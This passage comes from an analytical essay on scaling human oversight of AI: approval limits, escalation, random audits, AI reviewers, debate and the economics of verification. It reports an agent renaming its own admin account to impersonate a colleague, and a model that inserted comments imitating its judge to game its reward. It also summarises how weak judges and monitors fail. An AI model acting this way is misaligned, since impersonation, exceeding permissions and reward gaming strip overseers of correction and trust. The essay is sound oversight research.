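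Better AI weakens some of these reasons more than others. A more capable system makes fewer mistakes and is better at interpreting unclear instructions, or it asks one short question instead of submitting a whole contract. It helps less when people change their minds. If the wholesaler's owner decides overnight to stop buying from a certain country, the system can't follow the new preference until it learns of it, though it could occasionally ask her whether anything has changed. Legislators and courts decide who is legally responsible, and they may keep that responsibility with the owner however good the system becomes.

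People's wish to decide for themselves doesn't weaken as AI improves. A mother who wants to choose her daughter's name would not be pleased to find that a system that knew her tastes perfectly had already registered the name she was going to pick. The owner of a family firm might feel the same about closing the branch where her father started. But few people feel this way about many decisions, and nobody feels it about a routine order of packing tape. The wish to decide is therefore mostly a reason for deliberation, which need not grow with the number of contracts.

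There are exceptions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the main objections to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. One, raised by the Holy See among others, is that letting a machine decide whether a person lives or dies is wrong however advanced the machine is. Anyone who accepts this needs a human decision for each attack, so the number of decisions grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

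### Control over a system instead of each act

Diplomats and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define that phrase. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person may take part in every attack and still control nothing, for example if the job is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a description they take from the military analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two necessary conditions, neither of which mentions approval.

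The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

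Tracking concerns what the system would do in other circumstances, and someone who approves its actions one by one may learn little about that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail. It was responding to snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs but not in the husky photographs. A person approving each answer would have found nothing wrong until a husky appeared in the snow. Finding the fault earlier would have required testing the classifier on unusual pictures. The attention this testing takes depends on the variety of situations the system will encounter, so classifying a million more ordinary pictures would not increase it.

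Legal scholars and ethicists disagree about whether this is enough for weapons. Some hold that an operator has to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space, but they doubt that commanders at present could meet the tracing condition. Before each deployment, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon could comply with the laws of war there, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once. They also describe how everyone involved can fail to meet one half of the condition. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will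 answer for its use, while the commanders accept that they must answer for it but overestimate what it can do.

This account does not fully answer premise 3. It requires the system to respond to the reasons of some relevant person, who may be a designer or a legislator instead of the operator. A pricing system that reliably followed its developer's idea of good business could therefore be under meaningful human control without being under the wholesaler's control. The account also requires that people be able to verify the system's responsiveness, but it does not explain how they could do so in limited time.

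European law has a similar gap. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in operation, with measures proportional to their risks, autonomy and context of use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists what overseers must be able to do: understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly, remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or override an output, and stop the system, for instance with a stop button.

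None of this requires anyone to approve every output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the amount of checking grows with the number of matches. For other systems, the law leaves developers and users to find a form of oversight that works. Naito objects that provisions like Article 14 assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. A stop button doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone first has to notice that the system needs stopping.

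### Rules and budgets

Suppose the wholesaler's board spends five hours setting limits. The system may deal only with suppliers on an approved list, sign no contract above $50,000, commit no more than $2 million a day in total, and sign only contracts that the firm can cancel within a week. Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits. An AI agent acts through a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes as the software that translates a model's outputs into actions and can hold them at approval checkpoints. The harness can also refuse any action that breaks a limit without involving a person, so the board spends the same five hours whether the system signs 400 contracts a day or 400,000.

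If the firm limited only the size of each contract, 4,000 contracts a day could commit it to $200 million, and 400,000 could commit it to $20 billion. The daily total prevents this, but if it stays at $2 million permanently, the firm can use little of its system's growth, much as if it had kept to 40 contracts a day. The board can reconsider the total each time activity doubles, which takes about seven decisions for a hundredfold increase and about 13 for a ten-thousandfold increase. The attention required grows with the logarithm of activity, so even a board with 30 hours a year can manage it.

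One failed agent run shows what such limits can block. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A list of permitted actions that left out changes to user accounts would have blocked the renaming without anyone watching.

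*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run as its main example in a study of 95 other runs that failed. One control it considers is a task contract, an agreement that fixes the goal, the conditions that must hold, the permitted actions and the budget before work starts. The study counts task contracts among the controls that could have helped in most of the failures. A language model made that judgement by reading the records of each run, and no one tested it by running the agents again. Since every run in the sample had failed, the study also can't show how often such limits would have blocked an agent that was about to succeed. In 13 of the 95 runs, the fault arose when goals, permissions and budgets were set, so people need to write the limits carefully.

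Limits lose the owner some business. The approved list prevents the wholesaler from accepting a bargain from an unknown supplier, while a rival without a list can accept it. But if the limits rule out 2 per cent of the wholesaler's profitable deals, that share stays the same as the number of deals grows, whereas the delay from approval increases.

The overhead stays fixed only while the limits suit the business. When the firm enters a new country or starts buying a new kind of product, the board has to reconsider the limits, and it may set them too tight or too loose. Keeping the system's surroundings simple can save this effort. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving driverless cars their own lanes, so that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists never meets one. A wholesaler could similarly confine its system to standard contracts.

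The system can still do a lot of harm within the limits. Ten thousand $200 contracts with the same bad clause would break none of the board's rules. An owner who wants to find such problems has to choose some of the contracts to examine.

### Passing on the difficult cases

Firms have long saved the attention of their most knowledgeable people for problems others can't handle. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models this arrangement. Production workers learn to solve the easiest or most common problems and pass the rest to specialists. This makes sense because it is hard to find the right person for each problem. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reports that the evidence, though still sparse at the time, had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That evidence comes from firms where people did the work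 at every level.

Escalation applies the same idea to an AI system, which takes the workers' place and passes selected cases to a human. If q is the share of items that it escalates, people can examine all of these properly only if

V × q × L ≤ C

The manager can review 40 contracts a day. If the system prepares 4,000 a day, it can send her 1 per cent of them, but if it prepares 400,000, it can send her only 0.01 per cent. If it still sent 1 per cent, she would receive 4,000 contracts a day.

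The firm could add a layer of managers, as Garicano's firms do. A hundred managers could read the 4,000 escalated contracts and pass 1 per cent of them to the owner, who would still see 40 a day. But the firm would then employ a hundred times as many managers for a hundred times the work, so the total time its people spend on review would still grow in proportion to the work.

The share of contracts escalated to the manager may have to fall even faster than volume rises, because the cases that remain are the hardest. Naito recalls the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's observation that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least, namely watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. If the average escalated contract takes an hour to understand instead of twelve minutes, the manager can examine eight a day, so with 400,000 contracts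 only 0.002 per cent can be escalated.

How much an owner has to escalate also depends on how well the system's stated confidence predicts its errors. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not* at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and evaluating AI models. They gave 16 agent systems 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, then checked the results on the other half. Verdicts below the threshold would have gone to human review, and the rest would have been accepted unread. No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, and the calculation assumes that reviewers would settle 90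 per cent of them correctly.

On their own, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5 and 72.8 per cent. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that people and AI together got at least 76 per cent right, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6 per cent of its cases to review and GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent, a third more. The reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. The accuracy of such an arrangement is

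share let through × its accuracy + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

Sonnet 5 and its assumed reviewers were right on 85.6 per cent of the test cases, which implies that about 84 per cent of the verdicts that no reviewer read were right. For GPT-5.4, the implied figure is about 78 per cent.

A more accurate system isn't necessarily better at identifying the cases it got wrong. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was practically uncorrelated with this ability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists misstated confidence among the common weaknesses of language models. Some systems also used so few confidence levels that the threshold could hardly be adjusted. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a human.

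Shares of 30 or 40 per cent are far above the 1 per cent that the wholesaler's manager could handle. If her system needed 29.6 per cent of contracts reviewed, she could keep up with only 135 a day. That figure comes from one difficult task, though, and a system that met the target on its own would need no review. In the same study, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of cases to people once the target reached 85 per cent, but much of that result comes from the study's design. Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to beat the target by five percentage points, so an 85 per cent target required 90 per cent, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve even if they read everything. Escalation can't make the AI and the reviewer together more reliable than the better of the two, and when the AI is right more often than the reviewer, sending her a case makes a mistake more likely.

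A fixed percentage may also be the wrong target for a growing business. Naito argues that where errors do serious harm, people's tolerance depends on the number of failures rather than their share. At 99 per cent reliability, 4,000 contracts a day include 40 bad ones. Keeping the number at 40 with 400,000 contracts a day requires 99.99 per cent reliability.

Whatever the target, escalation works only if the agent itself, or a separate AI system that selects cases, detects that a case needs a person. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, 72 per cent of the records contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in only 31 per cent of the runs. These figures exclude runs that were rescued in time, so they understate how often agents notice errors. They still show that a run can fail without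 producing anything for a person to respond to.

### Random checks

An owner can learn about the cases that nobody escalated by examining a random sample of them. Suppose the manager checks 3,000 randomly chosen contracts and finds nothing wrong. If one contract in a thousand were bad, the chance of drawing 3,000 good ones would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5 per cent. She can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, if n random checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at that confidence level is about 3/n.

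This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of contracts, so 3,000 checks are as informative about 400 million contracts as about 400,000. At twelve minutes each, the checks take 600 hours, or 75 working days, however fast the system works. Premise 3 is therefore false for an owner who wants to know how good her system's work is on average.

The calculation assumes that she recognises every bad contract in the sample. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake's group, people caught only 39 per cent of silent defects. At that rate, a clean sample would show only that fewer than about one contract in 400 is bad. The checks also have to be independent. Chatrath and colleagues warn against counting repeated runs of one case as separate cases, and against ignoring that several cases come from the same patient or customer. If the 3,000 contracts involve only ten suppliers, the manager has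 learned a lot about those ten but little about other suppliers.

Her result also applies only to the system she tested. Chatrath and colleagues require fresh tests whenever the agent, its tools or the kind of work changes materially. If the developer releases four new versions a year, checking four samples of 3,000 takes 300 working days, which is more than one manager has in a year. The checking would take just as long if the firm signed a tenth as many contracts, because it depends on how often the system changes.

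Sampling keeps the manager's work constant, but not the harm that occurs before she finds a fault. Suppose she checks 40 random contracts a day out of 4,000, and the system begins to make a new kind of error in one contract in a thousand. On average it takes 25 days for her sample to include a faulty contract, and by then the firm has signed about 100 of them. If the system prepares 400,000 contracts a day, she still finds the error after 25 days on average, but the firm has signed about 10,000 faulty contracts. The expected number signed before she finds one is the daily volume divided by the daily sample. It doesn't depend on how common the error is, because a rarer error takes longer to find but does less damage each day. To keep the number at 100, her sample would have to grow as fast as the volume. The right to cancel any contract within a week would not let the firm undo most of the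 faulty ones, since they would be more than a week old when she found the first.

An upper limit on the error rate has the same difficulty. A limit of 0.1 per cent would still allow a million errors in a billion actions, which is about how many actions Anthropic analysed in a month. To be confident that a billion actions contained fewer than 1,000 errors, people would have to check three million of them and find no errors. At twelve minutes each, that would take about 300 people working for a year.

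Random checks are weakest against a single disastrous act. If one of a billion actions will ruin the firm, a random sample of 3,000 has a three-in-a-million chance of including it. Even a reviewer who found it would probably be too late to prevent it. Checking riskier actions more often improves the odds, if people can tell in advance which those are.

### How far a fixed amount of attention goes

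The following table applies these methods to the wholesaler, at twelve minutes for each contract that someone reads.

| What the firm wants | Review time at 4,000 contracts a day | Review time at 400,000 contracts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every contract | 800 hours a day | 80,000 hours a day |
| Examine the 1% that most need it | 8 hours a day | 800 hours a day |
| Find a new fault by random checks after about 100 bad contracts | 8 hours a day | 800 hours a day |
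| Estimate the error rate by random checks, to the same precision | 8 hours a day | 8 hours a day |
| Cap total spending, and revise the cap at each doubling | 5 hours once | about 35 more hours, spread over the growth |

In the last two rows, the firm controls an average or a total, and people can keep doing this with roughly the attention they have now, as long as the system and its work don't change too often. In the first and third rows, the firm wants to approve each contract or limit the number of bad ones, so the load on people grows with the activity. The second row would stay at eight hours if the share of hard cases fell a hundredfold.

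An owner who fears one disastrous act more than a slightly worse average can require her approval for kinds of action she defines in advance, such as deleting customer records or signing a contract that could bankrupt the firm, and let the rest proceed within limits. She gives up real authority over ordinary contracts but keeps it over those that could ruin her. A wholesaler may need to approve only a few actions even as the rest multiply, but an army that insists on a human decision before each attack has to approve every one. This approach fails when a dangerous act looks like ten thousand harmless ones, because no rule can pick it out for approval. Only someone who examined all of them closely would have a good chance of stopping it.

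## Can AI systems do the reviewing for their owners?

Another AI system could examine all ten thousand contracts closely. People's time is limited, but a firm can run more AI reviewers by buying more computing power. Its capacity to review might therefore grow as fast as the work, which would make premise 1 false.

### Tool, filter or replacement

An AI reviewer can be a tool, a filter or a replacement. A tool helps a person review faster, for instance by summarising a contract and pointing out unusual clauses. In terms of V × L ≤ C, this lowers L, the human time that each contract needs. A filter decides which contracts a person sees, which lowers V, the number of contracts that reach a person. A replacement approves or rejects contracts itself, which removes the human load.

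If the wholesaler's manager gets a tool that cuts her review time from twelve minutes per contract to three, and a filter that passes her one contract in ten, she can keep up with 1,600 contracts a day instead of 40. This fortyfold gain is fixed, so it only postpones the overload. By the formula for constant capacity, the delay is 14 years if the load grows 30 per cent a year, just over five years if it doubles every year, and about 19 months if it grows tenfold every year.

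A gain that keeps growing can do more. Let AI raise review capacity by a fraction h each year while the load grows by a fraction g, and let capacity start at s times the load. Naito shows that if g is larger than h, the load catches up after t years, where

t = ln s / (ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h))

If a firm starts with twice the reviewing capacity it needs and its reviewing load doubles every year, the load catches up with constant capacity in one year. It takes 2.4 years if capacity grows 50 per cent a year, and 13.5 years if capacity grows 90 per cent a year. If capacity also doubles every year, the load never catches up.

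A tool can't sustain such growth while a person still decides on every contract. If the manager spends nine of her twelve minutes reading and three deciding whether the firm wants the deal, even a perfect summary makes her only four times faster. A filter avoids this limit by sending her a smaller and smaller share of the contracts, but that leaves more of them to the AI's judgement alone. So review capacity can keep growing in step with AI only to the extent that AI judges in the person's place.

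Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested AI help for people fact-checking AI outputs. Combining AI and human ratings based on the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone, which supports using AI as a filter. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. A verdict is presumably quicker to read than the evidence for it, so the tool that saves the most time may also be the most likely to lead people to approve outputs without properly checking them.

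### Judging a more capable system

An AI reviewer is useful only if its judgements are good, and it may have to judge a system more capable than itself. A developer may have only last year's model to check this year's, and human reviewers will be less capable than the systems they review in more and more fields. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising stronger systems with weaker judges, human or AI.

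One such method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who might not have found the right answer alone chooses between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge only has to settle the points in dispute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge might have to read. In their scheme one system, Alice, writes out every step of a long computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he claims doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge checks only that step. Bob can point to a mistake if Alice has made one; otherwise, any step he picks will turn out to be correct. For a computation with m steps, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits. A million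 steps require about 23 bits, 20 to identify Bob's step and three to check it, and a billion steps require about 33.

If real debates worked like this, jobs could grow a thousandfold while each took only slightly longer to review. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that a simple rule can check their steps, and no such rule can decide whether a supplier of thirty years deserves another chance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes such questions by modelling human judgement as a source that answers yes or no, and looks for debates that rarely consult it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as their theory predicts.

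Debate also lowers L without lowering V, so a person who had to judge a short debate about each of 400,000 contracts a day would still be overloaded. Researchers therefore propose debate largely as a way to train AI systems. A person, or a weaker AI system, judges debates on a limited number of questions, and the developer uses the verdicts to train a system that then works on its own.

In another method, recursive assistance, AI helpers answer parts of a question that is too large for the judge. A manager who wants to know whether a foreign branch is well run could ask separate helpers about its contracts, staff and accounts, and each helper could pass parts of its question to others. Shah, Irpan and colleagues note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that the human combines the answers at first. The manager reads only a few answers however large the branch is, but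 those answers depend on many other helpers whose work she never sees.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges were right 84 per cent of the time after hearing two people debate, and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AI systems replaced the human debaters and adviser, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, so debate made no clear difference.

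Newer systems seem to debate well enough to help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell slightly, from 51 to 49 per cent.

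The improvement is real, but the final accuracy is low, since guessing would give 50 per cent. Small groups that voted after the debate, with more weight for confident members, reached 65 per cent, but each question took several people's time. Confidence could also help an owner decide which verdicts to accept. In a pool of judgements that were 61 per cent accurate overall, those made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were 75 per cent accurate, but they made up only 28 per cent of the pool.

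Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, a drop that may be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had a strong model propose answers to programming problems and abstract puzzles, a critic of the same strength agree or disagree, and a weaker model judge whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested and made no difference in the other two.

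In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after the critic gave its view, often just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds, though, an AI reviewer can slip into approving work without properly checking it, much as a person does, and a firm could test a reviewer for this before relying on it. They also found that a single critique produced most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, which would make this kind of review cheap to run.

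### Training a system to satisfy a judge

An AI judge has to be more reliable when a developer uses its verdicts as the reward for training another system, because that system learns to give whatever answers the judge rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They could check the judge's verdicts against the correct answers.

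Without a critic, the reward kept rising after the solutions began to get worse. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Kenton and colleagues trained the model to criticise solutions as well as write them, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was only about two points higher (74.7 per cent against 72.6), but accuracy held up for longer. That matters most where nobody knows the right answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

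Debate worked here only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In earlier trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, word limits also prevent critics from fully explaining subtle errors. The results may not carry over to contracts or policy, where people often can't establish afterwards who was right.

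### When the gap between judge and system widens

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The trained model then learned to exploit the judge faster. When the model could answer the critic, accuracy returned nearly to the level the stronger judge had reached with one critique. More argument can make up for some weakness in the judge, but it takes more computing.

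Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured strength by Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games for each one lost. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability. The overseer would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, hardly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by guessing, and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent of the time in the other games, which included finding a fault that the opponent had hidden in a program. Success rates fell further as the gap grew.

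Those estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time. The estimates also come from lines the researchers fitted to simplified games.

These results are probably too pessimistic for an owner with obedient AI, because the opponents in the games were trying to win, while an intent-aligned system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Its reviewer only has to catch honest mistakes. The Debate results were also encouraging in one respect, since judges improved with general ability while debaters did not get better at misleading them. An owner who upgrades her AI reviewer whenever she upgrades the system it reviews may be able to keep the gap between them steady.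 She can't upgrade human reviewers, so the gap between them and the system will keep widening.

The best method may depend on how much weaker the judge is than the AI advisers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This worked 6.3 per cent better than debate on average for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for two stronger groups.

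### AI reviewers on GitHub

Software companies already use AI reviewers at scale. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI was reviewing 84 per cent of pull requests by April 2026. Industry reports suggest that such tools can handle most code without people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on public pull requests from coding agents, comparing those on which reviewers had left comments but no formal verdict. Developers merged 45 per cent and abandoned 35 per cent of the 281 pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on. They merged 68 per cent and abandoned 22 per cent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

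Chowdhury and colleagues also examined the comments on the 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60 per cent of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments concerned anything important, such as a crash, a security hole or a design problem. They conclude that AI should assist human reviewers rather than replace them.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A low merge rate could mean that AI reviewers stopped more bad code, or that people had commented on the changes they already cared about and ignored the rest. Irrelevant comments may have discouraged developers, but the study didn't check whether merged pull requests had fewer of them. The AI reviewers also didn't strictly replace anyone, since in this sample they only commented and never gave approval by themselves. The figures do suggest that an AI reviewer can add to people's work, because if most of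 its comments are irrelevant, someone has to read them all to find the few that matter.

### Who checks the checker?

If the wholesaler's owner can't trust her AI system without checking its work, she seems to have no better reason to trust an AI reviewer. She could have another AI system check the reviewer, but then something has to check that system too. Naito argues that where a person is accountable, this chain of checks ends with a human reviewer, whose time is limited. On this view, relying on an unchecked AI reviewer means approving work that nobody has reviewed.

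Several imperfect AI checkers can be reliable together if their errors are independent. Suppose one contract in 100 is bad and a checker misses one in ten of the bad ones. Then one contract in 1,000 is bad and gets through. A second checker that independently misses one in ten reduces this to one in 10,000, and a third to one in 100,000. But if every checker misses the same tenth of the bad contracts, the second and third catch nothing the first one missed.

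AI systems trained on similar data may well share blind spots, and Chowdhury and colleagues note that AI reviewers often examine code written by agents from the same provider. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three, but that variety among the judges did matter. After discussing a debate, seven copies of one model became slightly less accurate, falling from 51 to 48 per cent, while seven judges from a mixture of models improved from 58 to 64 per cent. Judges who had the right answer but were in the minority gave it up 17 per cent of the time in single-model panels and 11 per cent of the time in mixed panels. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different invented backgrounds, so the mix of models may not account for the whole difference.

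The regress could also stop if checking is easier than producing. Finding a supplier who meets twelve requirements may take a long search, while confirming that a particular supplier meets them takes little work. A weak checker could then be good enough for a strong system, and each level of review would be easier than the one below. This fails when the checker has to look for something that may not be there. Confirming that a contract contains no harmful clause can require as much understanding as drafting the contract.

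Mathematics was harder to check than expected in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. A judge who found a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the final answer was right, which could mean solving the problem independently. In a further test, the critic learned to recognise correct solutions accurately but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth. An AI system may therefore detect an error without being able to convince a weaker judge of it.

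The owner can also audit the checker herself from time to time, estimating how often it fails without repeating its work. As with random checks, her effort doesn't grow with the number of contracts. If the checker catches all of 300 planted faults, it probably misses fewer than about 1 per cent of faults of that sort. People likewise test a thermometer against a standard instead of doubting every reading. But a thermometer measures only temperature, whereas, as Naito points out, a general-purpose AI system mixes facts, inferences and opinions that need different standards. One successful test therefore covers much less of what the system does.

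An audit of an AI reviewer is only as reliable as the person doing it. The people in the debate experiment were right 58 per cent of the time on unfamiliar subjects, so if they had audited an AI reviewer on those subjects, they would often have marked its correct verdicts as mistakes. Audits work best where someone eventually learns the truth, for example because the goods arrive late or the program crashes.

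Together these replies weaken the regress but don't remove it. The owner doesn't need a person to confirm every approval, but she does need evidence about the checker from outside the AI systems involved. AI review can grow with the work if people can get that evidence from a modest number of tests. Otherwise, adding AI reviewers mainly adds opinions of unknown quality.

### Is the owner still in charge?

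In the earlier arithmetic, the rival firm that pulled ahead let its AI handle approval. An owner who relies wholly on AI reviewers is doing the same. Approval no longer delays her, but it is still unclear whether she has given anything up by doing this.

If the AI reviewers are intent-aligned, there is a good case that their owner is still in charge, just as the head of a company with honest and competent auditors is. The reviewers apply her standards to every contract, while a manager with seven seconds for each applies hardly any. If she decides in the morning to stop buying from a certain country, they can enforce the decision on all of that afternoon's contracts. This comes close to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant people's reasons but doesn't require anyone to approve each act.

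The case assumes that the systems are doing what she wants, but she may have wanted review to establish that. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority over every contract but real authority only where she is informed, and all her information now comes from AI systems. She can still order them to stop, but she might not learn that she should. Human audits would give her another source of information, but then she would no longer be relying wholly on AI.

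People who value human judgement in itself would object to AI reviewers even if the owner could be certain that they were aligned. In their view, she hasn't made a decision just because it matches what she would have chosen. The difference is clearest when she has no settled preference. An AI reviewer that reaches the question of the thirty-year supplier can either guess what she would decide or ask her. If it guesses, she never works out what she thinks. Asking her takes up her time again, though she spends it deliberating rather than approving.

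The two views conflict most over decisions such as dismissals, prison sentences and military strikes. Someone who believes that a person must make these decisions can accept AI informing that person but not replacing them, however accurate it becomes.

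## When does the cost fall on one competitor and not on all?

If one inspector has to pass every new house in a town, builders may wait weeks for her, but none loses customers to another because of the wait. If one builder could skip the inspection, he would finish sooner and take business from the others, even though the inspector was working as fast as before. Under Premise 4, owners of AI systems can skip the equivalent inspection by letting their systems act unexamined. Where they can't, the need for human approval slows every competitor and makes reviewers expensive, but no competitor falls behind the others because of it.

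### When everyone has to wait

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how work that stays slow becomes relatively more expensive as other work speeds up. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians about half an hour to play, as it did when Beethoven wrote it. Factory workers now produce many times more in half an hour, so their wages have risen, and anyone who wants to hire musicians has to pay them enough to keep them from taking other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. This cost falls on all quartets, because none can take another's audience by playing faster.

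Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, an economy needs many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and machines can do only some of them. As machines do more, their output becomes cheap, and growth depends increasingly on the tasks that are essential but hard to speed up. Suppose approval is one of these tasks. In a simple version of the model, with invented weights,

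output = 1 / (0.05/H + 0.95/A)

where H is the amount of human attention and A the amount of AI work. Both start at 1, and H stays there. If each earns what a little more of it would add to output, the results are as follows:

| AI work | Output | Share of income that goes to human attention | Pay for an hour of attention (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 48 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 282 |
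| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 385 |

This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy, so output can never exceed twenty times its starting level. But if everyone needs human approval and nobody can replace it, the growth of AI makes reviewers rich and gives them more bargaining power.

The result depends on people continuing to do the same tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the human share of income can stay level instead of rising. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a model by Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually do every task that growth depends on. In that model, total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

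High pay for reviewers also encourages each firm to look for ways to avoid using them. When approval takes 5 per cent of a firm's income, dropping it saves little, but at 84 per cent it would save most of the firm's income. A concert hall can't save money by replacing its quartet with a recording, because the audience would notice, but customers who receive a contract usually can't tell whether a manager has read it.

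Experienced reviewers don't necessarily make checking cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn of a "verification cost disease", in which experts' pay rises faster than their speed. If a more experienced reviewer checks a contract in a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much an hour, each check costs twice as much. Every firm that uses such experts pays this higher cost, but a firm that does without them gains an advantage.

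### Cheap to do, expensive to check

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around this difference. Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. It also has a cost to verify, meaning the cost for a person to establish whether the AI did what was intended:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

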